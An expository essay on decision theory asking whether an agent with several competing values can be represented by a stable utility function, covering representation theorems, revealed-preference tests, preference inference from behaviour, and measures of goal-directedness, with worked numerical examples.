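# Whether a system with many competing values can be described by a stable utility function

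## What is a utility function, and what does the question ask?

In decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, a utility function is a rule that assigns each outcome a number so that the agent chooses the outcome with the highest number. When the agent doesn't know which outcome an action will bring, it chooses the action with the highest expected number, which is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to describe on a single scale the behaviour of agents who may care about many things.

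Until the early twentieth century, most writers took utility to be a psychological quantity, often the balance of pleasure over pain. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describe this history but use "utility" to mean a measure of whatever motivates the agent, including bodily cravings, moral commitments, and the wish to be a certain kind of person. In this sense, pleasure is only one value among others, and a utility function must reflect all of them at once. The question is whether one function can do that and continue to do so over time.

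Suppose an agent has to get home in the evening and can walk, take the bus or cycle. It values safety, pleasure and low cost. It scores each action from 0 to 10 on each value, multiplies each score by a weight for how much that value counts, adds up the products and chooses the action with the highest total.

| Action | Safety (weight 0.5) | Pleasure (weight 0.3) | Cheapness (weight 0.2) | Total |
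|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 6 | 8 | 10 | 3.0 + 2.4 + 2.0 = 7.4 |
| Bus | 9 | 4 | 7 | 4.5 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 7.1 |
| Cycle | 3 | 9 | 9 | 1.5 + 2.7 + 1.8 = 6.0 |

The agent walks, although it would have taken the bus if it valued only safety and the bicycle if it valued only pleasure. Its choice rule is the procedure that turns scores and weights into one action. Psychologists call this rule Weighted Additive, and *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) lists it among three standard models of how people decide. The weighted total that this agent computes is a utility function. But an agent could also choose by a vote among its values, or by letting one value veto an option, without computing a total. To ask whether such an agent has a utility function, we need a definition that starts from its choices.

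### From preferences to numbers

A menu is the set of options available at one choice. An agent's preferences compare these options two at a time. For example, it may prefer walking over taking the bus, prefer taking the bus over walking, or be indifferent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out two conditions on these comparisons. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and the same holds for "at least as good as".

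Neither condition is trivial for an agent with many values. On completeness, the encyclopedia asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Its example against transitivity is a car buyer who compares each pair of cars by the feature that stands out, which is speed for the first pair, safety for the next and beauty for the last. Some philosophers think such a buyer may reasonably have circular preferences. John Broome replies that the desirability of a fully described car cannot depend on which car it is compared with. In his view, either the comparison changes the option, and the description should include that change, or it makes no difference.

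How serious the doubts about completeness are depends on how we define a preference. If a preference is a disposition to choose, completeness is guaranteed, because the agent always ends up doing something. If it is a judgement that one option is better, the agent may have no judgement to report. Most philosophers hold the second view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But the question about stable utility functions is mostly about choices, so it is natural to start by treating preferences as dispositions to choose. One drawback is that a choice need not show which option the agent likes best. In *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, Dean (2015) gives the example of a customer who buys a bottle in a large wine shop, almost certainly without having looked at every bottle.

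Some utility function $u$ represents an agent's preferences over a finite set of options if and only if those preferences are complete and transitive. "Represents" means that $u(A) \geq u(B)$ exactly when the agent finds A at least as good as B.

To see why, we can score each option by counting how many options in the set it is at least as good as, including itself. If A is at least as good as B, then by transitivity A is at least as good as everything that B is at least as good as, so A's score is no lower than B's. If the agent strictly prefers A, A's score is higher, because its count includes A and B's does not. Completeness guarantees that in every pair, at least one option is at least as good as the other, so the scores put the options in exactly the agent's order. Conversely, preferences that follow numbers must be complete and transitive, because any two real numbers are comparable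 and "at least as large as" is transitive.

Only the order of the numbers matters here. The totals 7.4, 7.1 and 6.0 represent the commuter's preferences among its three actions, and so do 3, 2 and 1, or 1,000, 8 and −5. Any change that keeps the order leaves every choice among these options the same. On this evidence alone, it makes no sense to ask whether the commuter likes walking a little more than the bus or a lot more.

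### Lotteries and expected utility

A ranking of outcomes is not enough to choose between actions when their results are uncertain. *Values*, a page from a wiki on agent foundations (the attempt to define an agent in general mathematical terms), gives a simple example. Going left leaves the world as it is, while going right may make it better or worse. An agent that knows only that good is better than neutral and neutral is better than bad can't tell which way to go.

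The agent also can't just average the numbers it happens to have. The encyclopedia compares an even gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 with an even gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the averages become 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

The remedy, which Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944, is to let the agent choose among lotteries, which are options that yield different outcomes with stated probabilities. The resulting utilities show the relative distances between outcomes as well as their order. For example, someone might prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the odds until they are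 indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

This assumes that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility in the first place. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed what that assumption amounts to. Write the expected utility of a lottery $L$ with outcomes $O_k$ and probabilities $p_k$ as

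$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(O_k).$$

Their theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries one can build from them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. It has four axioms:

1. Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. Transitivity: its comparisons do not run in a circle.
3. Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to the agent as B for certain.
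4. Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so when each of them comes with the same chance of being replaced by the same third thing.

The preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function $u$ on outcomes such that the agent always ranks lotteries by the expected value of $u$.

Continuity sounds wrong to many people when A is death and C is a gain of ten dollars. But according to the encyclopedia, the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, accepting a very small chance of A to get C. Independence requires the agent to judge each possible outcome without regard to what else might have happened, which allows the formula to be a sum.

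The only harmless changes to the numbers now are multiplying all the utilities by the same positive constant and adding the same constant to each. For example, utilities of 1, 4 and 5 for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff work as well as 0, 3/4 and 1, because $u' = 4u + 1$. Utilities of 0, 1/2 and 1 would keep the order of the holidays but would not match the choices among lotteries.

For an agent with several values, a weighted sum that picks the right action among certain outcomes need not be its utility function for lotteries. The commuter's weighted totals are 7.4 for walking, 7.1 for the bus and 6.0 for cycling. If these are also its utilities for lotteries, it should be indifferent between the bus and a gamble on walking or cycling when the chance of walking is about 0.79, since the gamble's expected total is then 7.1. Suppose it instead demands a chance of 0.9. It may still satisfy all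 four axioms, but then the function that represents its choices among lotteries puts the bus at 0.9 on a scale where cycling is 0 and walking is 1, rather than at the 0.79 implied by the weighted totals.

One commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known from the start, as in a casino. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem drops this assumption. In his theorem, an agent chooses among acts whose results depend on the state of the world, such as going for a stroll with or without an umbrella. If the choices satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a probability for each state and a utility for each outcome. His axioms are more demanding about which acts the agent must be able to rank, including some that nobody could perform, such as one that brings a miserable wet stroll whether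 or not it rains.

### A representation is not a mechanism

All these theorems start with preferences and derive the utility function from them. Easwaran, in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, calls this the orthodox view and argues for an alternative. On the orthodox view, saying that an agent maximises a utility function means only that its choices have a certain pattern; the agent need not contain the function or consult it.

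Two different mechanisms can produce the same pattern of choices. Suppose an agent records only whether each option is safe, pleasant and cheap, yes or no. An adding agent gives 4 points for safe, 2 for pleasant and 1 for cheap, and picks the highest total. Another agent uses Take The Best, a rule that goes through the considerations in order of importance and stops at the first one that tells the options apart. It checks safety first, then pleasantness if safety doesn't decide, then cheapness if the options are still tied. The two agents always make the same choice because 4 is more than 2 + 1 and 2 is more than 1, so no combination of lesser advantages outweighs a greater one. The totals from 0 to 7 are therefore a utility function for both agents, even though the second never adds anything.

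Choices can still be evidence about mechanisms, because the two agents can choose differently when scores are graded rather than yes-or-no. If the bus in the table above scored 7 for safety instead of 9, the adder, with its weights of 4, 2 and 1, would walk, by 50 points to 43, while the agent that looks at safety first would take the bus. Tallying, the remaining model in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, counts every consideration equally. It would differ from both even with yes-or-no scores, since it prefers an option that is pleasant and cheap to one that is merely safe. So choices from the right menu can often distinguish mechanisms, but the fact that a utility function fits the choices doesn't show which mechanism produced them.

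Different numbers can also represent the same preferences under uncertainty. *Realism and representations in decision theory* gives five examples in which an agent's probabilities are replaced with other numbers, yet some utility function and some rule for combining the two still generate the same preferences. The simplest is to multiply every probability by ten, which makes every expected utility ten times as large and doesn't change the ranking.

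*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* accepts this and treats it as an advantage. Even if psychologists found 23 distinct factors that excite and inhibit one another in an intricate network, the notes would model the whole network by a single utility function and take no position on the underlying psychology. The argument for a single function is that an agent facing a decision has to make a single choice. It cannot do one thing on moral grounds and another on emotional grounds, so its motives must somehow combine into an overall ranking. But having to make a single choice only means that the agent picks one option from each menu. Its choices from different menus may not fit one ranking, and the question is whether they do.

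### Three questions of rising strength

According to the LessWrong post, people argue for and against utility functions without saying which claim they mean. The claim might be that the first human-level AI will behave as if it maximised a utility function, or that people's values would settle into one after enough reflection. Claims about agents with competing values are similarly ambiguous, so it helps to ask three questions separately.

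*Does any utility function match the choices the agent has already made?* This is the weakest requirement, but an agent can still fail it. Dean describes one that picks x from {x, y}, y from {y, z} and z from {x, z}. Any matching function would need $u(x) > u(y) > u(z) > u(x)$, which is impossible. If the observer sees one chosen option per menu and rules out indifference, a matching function exists exactly when the choices contain no such cycle of any length. Indifference must be ruled out because an observer could otherwise fit any choices by supposing that the agent is indifferent between everything, and would learn nothing by doing so. Describing the outcomes flexibly enough has much the same effect.

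*Does the function also predict choices from new menus?* A function that fits past choices may not. Suppose an observer has seen the commuter choose only once, walking when all three actions were available. A function that ranks the bus second fits that choice, and so does one that ranks cycling second, but they predict different choices when the commuter cannot walk. Observing a choice from every menu is rarely practical. Dean notes that $n$ options make $2^n - 1$ menus, which is 1,023 for ten options.

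There may also be no utility function that fits an agent's choices. Suppose someone takes the medium slice of cake when the plate holds a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the small slice when there is no large one. The first choice requires a function that ranks medium above small, and the second requires the reverse, so no function of the slices alone fits both. If we again leave indifference aside, the general condition for a fit is that whatever the agent chooses from a large menu, it must also choose from any smaller menu that still contains it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* restores the fit by letting utility depend on more than the cake, for instance on whether one is taking the largest slice on the plate. This changes the function's domain, the set of things to which it assigns numbers, and so can change the answer to the question.

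*Does the same function hold at later times?* Suppose the commuter hears of a robbery nearby and its weights change to 0.7 for safety, 0.2 for pleasure and 0.1 for cheapness. Walking now totals 6.8 and the bus 7.8, so the agent takes the bus. One function predicted its choice from every menu of the three actions before the news, and a different one does so afterwards. Neither function covers both periods, because the agent has reversed its preference between walking and taking the bus.

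Some reversals like this are compatible with a stable utility function. For example, someone might want an invitation to a party, stop wanting it after learning that Bob will be there, and want it again after learning that the beer is free. The person's beliefs about the party have changed, but the utility of an evening with or without Bob and free beer may not have. The commuter's news could work the same way if it changed the agent's estimate of how dangerous walking is. In the example, however, it changed the weight on safety and not the scores, so the agent now trades safety against pleasure at a different rate.

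An agent that passes a stricter test also passes the looser ones, but the reverse doesn't always hold. A utility function can match the cake eater's first choice, but it stops matching at the next menu. For the commuter, one function matches the choices from every menu until the weights change.

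## Can any behaviour be described as maximising a utility function?

The cake eater who takes the medium slice only when there is a larger one on the plate has no utility function over slices. But the definition of a utility function does not limit it to slices. If the function may also depend on the situation and the action, then every agent whose past determines its next action can be described as maximising some utility function. The proof is short. People disagree about how much we can learn about the agent from such a function.

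### A function that fits every agent

An agent's history is the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far, and its policy is the rule that picks its next action from that history. For any policy $\pi$, we can give each action $a$ after each history $h$ the utility

$$u(h, a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \pi(h) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The utility function gives 1 to the action the agent will take and 0 to every alternative, so the agent always takes the action with the highest utility. This is true however many values the agent has, and whether its choice rule adds up their scores, counts their votes or lets one of them veto an option, because $\pi$ already includes all of that and the utility function just copies the result.

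Daniel Dewey, in an early version of *Learning What to Value* (2011), applied this idea to what he called O-maximizers, agents that judge possible futures by their own utility function instead of collecting rewards from outside. He concluded that such agents have no characteristic pattern of behaviour, because any agent can be written as an O-maximizer. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave a version of the argument that uses utility functions over whole histories. The research group AI Impacts summarises the result in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*: whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

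The function needs a small change when an agent's actions affect how long it keeps acting. Suppose an agent runs for at most ten steps, and its policy is to press its off switch at the third step and wait at every other step. Following this policy gives a total $u$ of 3. If the agent waited at the third step instead, it would get 0 for that step but 1 for each of the seven steps after it, for a total of 9, so the policy doesn't maximise the sum. We can fix this by giving 1 to a complete history in which every action agrees with the policy, and 0 to every other history.

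Agents that choose at random are a harder case. Expected utility is an average, so a coin flip between two actions can't have a higher expected utility than the better action. A utility function over actions and histories can make the agent indifferent between the two actions, which permits the coin flip, but it can't make the coin flip the only best choice.

The obvious objection to the construction is that nobody can calculate the function without first knowing what the agent will do. An observer has to run the policy to predict the next action, and labelling that action with a 1 adds nothing to the prediction. The agent doesn't need the numbers either. Defenders reply that the construction puts all agents into one form, so we can apply general theorems and compare very different agents, such as a person and a machine. This is true, but a theorem that holds for every function of this kind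 holds for every policy, so it can't rule out any behaviour.

There is a similar debate about utility functions for humans. Critics grant that some immensely complicated function could match a person's choices. But they argue that endlessly many other kinds of model could too, and that we should pick the one that is most useful and least likely to mislead. One rival is decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend published in 1993. It holds that a person's attention moves back and forth between the possible consequences of each action. Each moment of attention strengthens the pull of one action or another, and the person acts when one pull reaches a threshold. Under time pressure the threshold is low, so people tend to stay with whatever they already leaned towards. With a higher threshold, a better option has more time to win. The theory therefore predicts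 how long people deliberate and how a deadline changes their choices, which a list of utilities does not.

The 1-or-0 construction answers part of this criticism, because the function need not be immensely complicated. It is only slightly more complicated than the model of the person it is built from. But that model alone then determines which behaviour scores 1, and we still have to decide which model to use.

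### Fixing the domain

The construction succeeds because we choose the domain to suit the agent. Theorems about utility functions take a set of outcomes as given, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms leave open whether those outcomes are slices of cake, states of the world or whole histories. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, defines utility on trajectories, which are whole courses of events, and then asks why we should expect agents to maximise its expected value. With a domain this wide, watching an agent can't refute the claim that it maximises expected utility, because the agent lives through only one trajectory and we can always suppose that it ranked that one highest.

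The claim can fail with a narrower domain. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) gives an example with fruit. Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange. She seems to value an orange at 4 apples or more in the first trade, but at 2 or fewer in the second.

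Letting the worth of an apple depend on how many she already has doesn't help. If she makes only trades that leave her with a bundle she likes at least as much, she must like 5 apples and an orange at least as much as 8 apples and an orange. No utility function over bundles of fruit can represent that preference if she also prefers having more apples. She has also lost three apples she could have kept by not trading.

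A utility function over histories can easily fit Alice's behaviour. Perhaps she enjoys trading, or enjoys exactly this sequence of trades, in which case she has lost nothing by her own standard. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* replies that being able to make sense of her behaviour in this way doesn't show that it makes sense. On this view, whether Alice is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs she actually has. If she cares about fruit, she has made a mistake, however an observer explains her trades.

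This reply seems right, but it requires evidence about Alice's preferences beyond her trades, such as what she says she wants or how she reaches her decisions. An observer who has only the trades must pick the domain on other grounds, which often isn't difficult. A bacterium swimming to find food has limited energy, so a biologist can treat food and energy as the outcomes and check whether the bacterium wastes them.

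We can also widen the utility function's domain slightly instead of extending it to whole histories. In an experiment by the economist Maurice Allais, people typically prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Give $0 a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of $v$. The first preference requires $1 > 0.9v$, so $v$ must be below 10/9. The second requires $0.45v > 0.5$, so $v$ must be above 10/9, which means no utility function over sums of money can satisfy both.

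We can fit both preferences by making certainty part of the outcome, so that a guaranteed million has a utility of $1 + c$. With $v = 1.2$ and $c = 0.1$, the first comparison is 1.1 against 1.08 and the second is 0.54 against 0.5. But $c$ is an extra number that we chose to fit these preferences. If it can take a new value for every choice, the function predicts nothing about choices we haven't seen. If we hold $c$ at 0.1, the function predicts that the person will give up the certain million once the chance of $5 million exceeds about 92%, which an experiment can check.

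*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* accepts that people may value the feeling of certainty, but says this departs from expected utility theory, in which probabilities only multiply utilities and have no value themselves. It argues that, in practice, a minute of feeling certain is rarely worth giving up a good chance of another $4 million, so someone who defends the choice this way has probably misjudged what matters to them.

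### Testing a function against purchases

Economists can test for a utility function when the domain is fixed in advance. The domain is the set of bundles of goods a shopper could buy, and the economist records the prices and the shopper's purchase on several occasions. The economist also assumes that the shopper prefers more of each good to less, because otherwise indifference between all bundles could explain any purchases.

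On occasion $t$, the shopper faces prices $p^t$ and buys the bundle $x^t$, spending $p^t \cdot x^t$. If another bundle would have cost no more, the shopper could have bought it instead, so the purchase reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good. If the other bundle would have cost less, the shopper could have bought it and a little extra, so the purchase reveals that $x^t$ is better.

Under the generalised axiom of revealed preference, these comparisons must not contradict each other. If a chain of purchases reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good as $x^s$, then the purchase of $x^s$ must not reveal that $x^s$ is better than $x^t$.

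Here is a shopper who violates the axiom with only two purchases of two goods:

| Prices | Bundle bought | Amount spent | Cost of the other bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 4 + 1 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The shopper spends 5 each time, when the other bundle costs 4. The first purchase implies that the shopper prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2), and the second implies the opposite, so no increasing utility function over bundles fits both purchases.

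In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that the axiom is also sufficient. If a finite set of purchases satisfies it, some increasing utility function fits them all. His theorem turns the search for a function into a search for a utility $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases,

$$u_s \leq u_t + \lambda_t \,(p^t \cdot x^s - p^t \cdot x^t).$$

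For the shopper in the table, these conditions become $u_2 \leq u_1 - \lambda_1$ and $u_1 \leq u_2 - \lambda_2$. Adding them gives $\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 \leq 0$, which is impossible because $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are both positive.

A second shopper buys (1, 3) at prices (2, 1) and (3, 1) at prices (1, 2). The shopper spends 5 each time, when the other bundle would have cost 7, so neither purchase reveals a preference between the two bundles. The conditions hold with both utilities at 0 and both $\lambda$s at 1. One function that fits is the smaller of $2a + b$ and $a + 2b$, where $a$ and $b$ are the amounts of the two goods. It equals 5 at both purchases, and no bundle the shopper could have afforded on either occasion has a higher value.

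A single slip in a thousand purchases is enough to fail a yes-or-no test. Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious the failure is. We multiply the shopper's spending by a fraction $e$ and count another bundle as available only if it costs no more than the reduced amount. The index is the largest $e$ for which the contradictions disappear.

For the first shopper, setting $e$ to 0.9 reduces the budget to 4.5. The other bundle still costs less, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the budget is 4, which is exactly what the other bundle costs. Each purchase now implies only that the chosen bundle is at least as good as the other, and a utility function can satisfy both comparisons by ranking the bundles equally. The index is therefore 0.8. Roughly speaking, the shopper wasted up to a fifth of its money by the standard of its own choices.

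Even a shopper who chooses at random can pass the test. Suppose a shopper with the two budgets in the table picks a random point on each budget line. On the first line, the amount of the first good can be anything from 0 to 2.5, and the bundle would also have been affordable on the second occasion only if that amount is at least 5/3, which happens a third of the time. The same is true of the second purchase with the goods swapped. A contradiction requires both, so the random shopper fails only one time in nine. Passing the test with two purchases is therefore weak evidence that a shopper has a utility function. A longer record, with many budget lines that cross, gives a random shopper more chances to fail.

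A utility function that fits past purchases can also predict new ones. Suppose the second shopper now has 4 to spend and both goods cost 1. Every increasing function that fits the earlier purchases predicts that the shopper will buy between 1 and 3 units of the first good. For example, the shopper won't buy (0.5, 3.5). That bundle would have cost 4.5 on the first occasion, when the shopper spent 5 on (1, 3), so (1, 3) must have higher utility. At the new prices (1, 3) costs 4, so the shopper can buy it instead. Similar reasoning rules out every bundle with less than 1 or more than 3 units of the first good, and these bundles make up half of the new budget line.

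If we widen the domain so that utility may depend on prices as well as the bundle, the first shopper's purchases no longer conflict, because (2, 1) bought at one set of prices and (2, 1) bought at another are different outcomes. There could be a good reason to do this, for instance if the shopper is buying presents and likes them to be expensive. But every bundle at the new prices is then an outcome that has never come up. Unless we add a rule for how prices affect utility, any purchase the shopper makes can fit a utility function on the wider domain.

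### What a good fit leaves open

Even when a function fits over a sensible domain, others usually fit as well. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes a hospital administrator who accepts every option that saves lives for less than $500,000 each and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000 per life. If no options fall in between, his choices are consistent with valuing a life at either $510,000 or $590,000. An observer could narrow the range by offering him an option at $550,000 per life.

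Other ambiguities remain no matter how many choices we observe. Suppose the commuter, who used to walk, now takes the bus. It may now give safety more weight. Or its weights may be the same, but an exaggerated fear of the dark has lowered walking's safety score from 6 to 5 and its total to 6.9, just below the bus's total. The commuter chose what it values most if the first explanation is right, but made a mistake if the second is.

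*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It studies inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent wants from its behaviour. It models a person as a reward function $R$, which gives a number to each action in each state, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. An observer who sees the policy $\pi$ looks for a pair $(p, R)$ such that $p(R) = \pi$.

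The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner (a map from reward functions to policies) outputs $\pi$ when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that outputs $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function, even when the observer knows the whole policy, so more data won't help.

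One might hope to dismiss such planners as contrived and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too, because the following three pairs all produce the right policy and are all very simple:

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Produces the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |
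| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the policy's action, 0 for any other |

The second pair uses the same function as the construction that fits every agent.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Applying the planner to the reward in any pair that fits gives us the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. We can build each of the three pairs from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as a pair that fits can be. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the explanation we would find reasonable, in which the person has certain goals and biases, is more complex. Its exact opposite, in which the person wants the reverse of everything and plans in reverse, is about equally complex. We therefore can't use a preference for simplicity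 even to determine whether the person likes or dislikes what they pursue.

The result isn't fully rigorous, because program length depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the reasonable explanation has the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, but acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also consider how badly a helper could do without knowing the reward function of the person being helped. The helper's regret is how much less its policy achieves, by the person's reward function, than the best policy would. Using an earlier theorem, they conclude that whatever the helper does, its regret for some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy and any reward function. The helper can't rule out that reward function from the person's behaviour, which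 is compatible with every reward function.

How much this matters depends on what the utility function is for. If it only has to match the commuter's choices, we don't need to know whether the commuter took the bus out of fear or concern for safety. We do need to know this to help the commuter, or to predict what it will do once the street is better lit. Armstrong and Mindermann think that observers can make progress by adding assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They note that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, which suggests that people already share such assumptions.

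The tests on shoppers also rely on such an assumption. They fix the planner in advance by assuming that the shopper always buys the best bundle they can afford, then check whether any increasing utility function would lead this planner to make the observed purchases. With the planner and the domain both fixed, there may be no such function.

### When a utility function tells us something

Shah used the 1-or-0 construction to argue that having a utility function is different from having a goal. A post titled *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument that we can't infer a goal from the fact that a utility function fits, because any behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is directed at a goal. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that gives 1 to twitching, but few people would say it is trying to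 achieve anything. The post accepts this argument as technically sound but says Shah misses a connection between coherence and goals. We therefore need a way to tell when a utility function does more than relabel the behaviour.

One suggestion is that the function should be shorter than a list of the choices it explains. Ten options make 45 pairs, so a full list of an agent's pairwise choices has 45 entries, while a utility function has only ten. The saving is far greater with lotteries. There are infinitely many lotteries over ten outcomes, but ten numbers determine the agent's choices among all of them if it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The 1-or-0 function generally saves nothing, because it has to record what the agent does after every history.

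However, the twitching robot shows that brevity isn't enough. "Give 1 to twitching" is a very short utility function, but "it always twitches" is just as short and doesn't mention utility. We need to compare the utility function with the best description that doesn't use one.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we can explain a system either by its mechanism or by its beliefs and goals, and that the second explanation is more helpful for some systems. Describing a system as a device means stating directly which outputs follow which inputs, while describing it as an agent means stating what function it optimises. The paper then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each description from the system's behaviour alone.

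Suppose we watch an object make ten moves. Each move has a probability of 0.9 under the best agent description and 0.5 under the best device description. The ten moves together are about 357 times as probable if the object is an agent. If we initially thought a device was 100 times as likely as an agent, the odds now favour an agent by about 3.6 to 1.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) reports that Orseau and colleagues give utility functions with shorter programs a higher starting probability, so a function that merely copies a complicated policy starts with a lower one. Orseau and colleagues also allow for agents that sometimes act at random, so one odd move doesn't refute the agent description. They demonstrate the method only on objects moving around a toy grid.

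MacDermott and colleagues propose a different measure, which asks how well a utility function predicts a system's behaviour compared with random guessing. A utility function by itself doesn't say how competent the system is at maximising it. So for each level of expected utility that the system could reach, they take the policy that reaches this level while otherwise being as random as possible. This gives a range of predictions, from a hopeless pursuer of the goal to a perfect one. The score of the system is the predictive success of whichever policy in the range predicts it best:

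$$\mathrm{MEG}_u(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi \Big[ \sum_D \Big( \log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|} \Big) \Big].$$

$\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\pi'$ ranges over the predicting policies, $D$ is each of the system's decisions, and $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at that decision. The last term is the success of a random guess among the $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ available actions. MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness.

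In their example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The proposed utility function gives 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The policy that best predicts the mouse's behaviour also goes towards the cheese with a probability of 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

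Multiplying the utilities by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the score, as we would want. A system scores 0 for any utility function that its actions can't influence. When no particular function is specified, MacDermott and colleagues look for the one in a class of functions that best predicts the system's behaviour. They rule out the trivial construction by not letting utility depend on the system's own actions.

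For a system with several values, this kind of measure can show whether a proposed utility function leaves something out. Suppose a cat is beside the cheese half the time. The mouse always goes to the cheese when there is no cat and always runs the other way when there is one. A utility function that counts only cheese scores 0, because the mouse approaches the cheese exactly half the time. A function that gives 1 for cheese and −2 for meeting the cat scores the full 0.69. Widening the domain to include the cat improves the predictions here because the same two numbers apply wherever the cheese and the cat are.

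The measure has one of the ambiguities that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 on the function that rewards getting it, because the score reflects only how unlikely the result is to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could give a negative score to any policy that does worse than chance. This would separate the two mice if we assume that a mouse that avoids cheese doesn't want it, but we can't use the score to test that assumption.

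## When do several values combine into one utility function?

When an agent adds up its scores with fixed weights, the total is a utility function, as with the commuter. If the agent also ranks lotteries by their expected total, it satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

An agent that adds its values together gets the same result whether it adds them before or after averaging over the possible outcomes. Suppose it faces an even gamble between an outcome that scores 6 and 8 on two values and one that scores 2 and 4. The outcomes total 14 and 6, which average 10. The average scores on the two values are 4 and 6, which also add up to 10. With most other ways of combining values, the order changes the result.

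### Separability

It is harder to say when addition is the right way to describe an agent's preferences. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants to rent a flat and weighs up two of them:

| | Small central flat, £800 a month | Larger suburban flat, £600 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Location | +2 | −2 |
| Size | −1 | +3 |
| Price | −3 | −1 |
| Total | −2 | 0 |

The suburban flat scores higher. But suppose the tenant also lists the commute and the time they have to get up, and for each gives the central flat +1 and the suburban flat −1. The central flat now scores higher, 0 to −2, although neither flat has changed, because the tenant has counted location three times.

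To avoid this, the tenant's preferences about one attribute must not depend on the others. The attributes themselves can still be correlated, as they are when central flats usually cost more. Preferences are weakly separable if the ranking of two options that differ in a single attribute never depends on the attributes they share. For example, a tenant might always prefer the cheaper of two flats with the same size and location. Preferences are strongly separable if this also holds for options that differ in several attributes.

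In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu proved that, when at least three attributes matter, complete and transitive preferences have an additive representation if and only if they are strongly separable. (He needed a further technical condition for some infinite sets of options, and two attributes require a stronger condition called double cancellation.)

Some preferences cannot be represented by adding up a separate score for each value. A tenant might prefer a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m² when both cost £500 a month, but prefer the beach flat when both cost £400, perhaps because the beach is only worth having with some money left over to enjoy it. Since the two flats cost the same in each comparison, the score for price cancels out. The combined score for size and location would then have to be higher for the central flat to fit the first preference and lower to fit the second,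 which is impossible.

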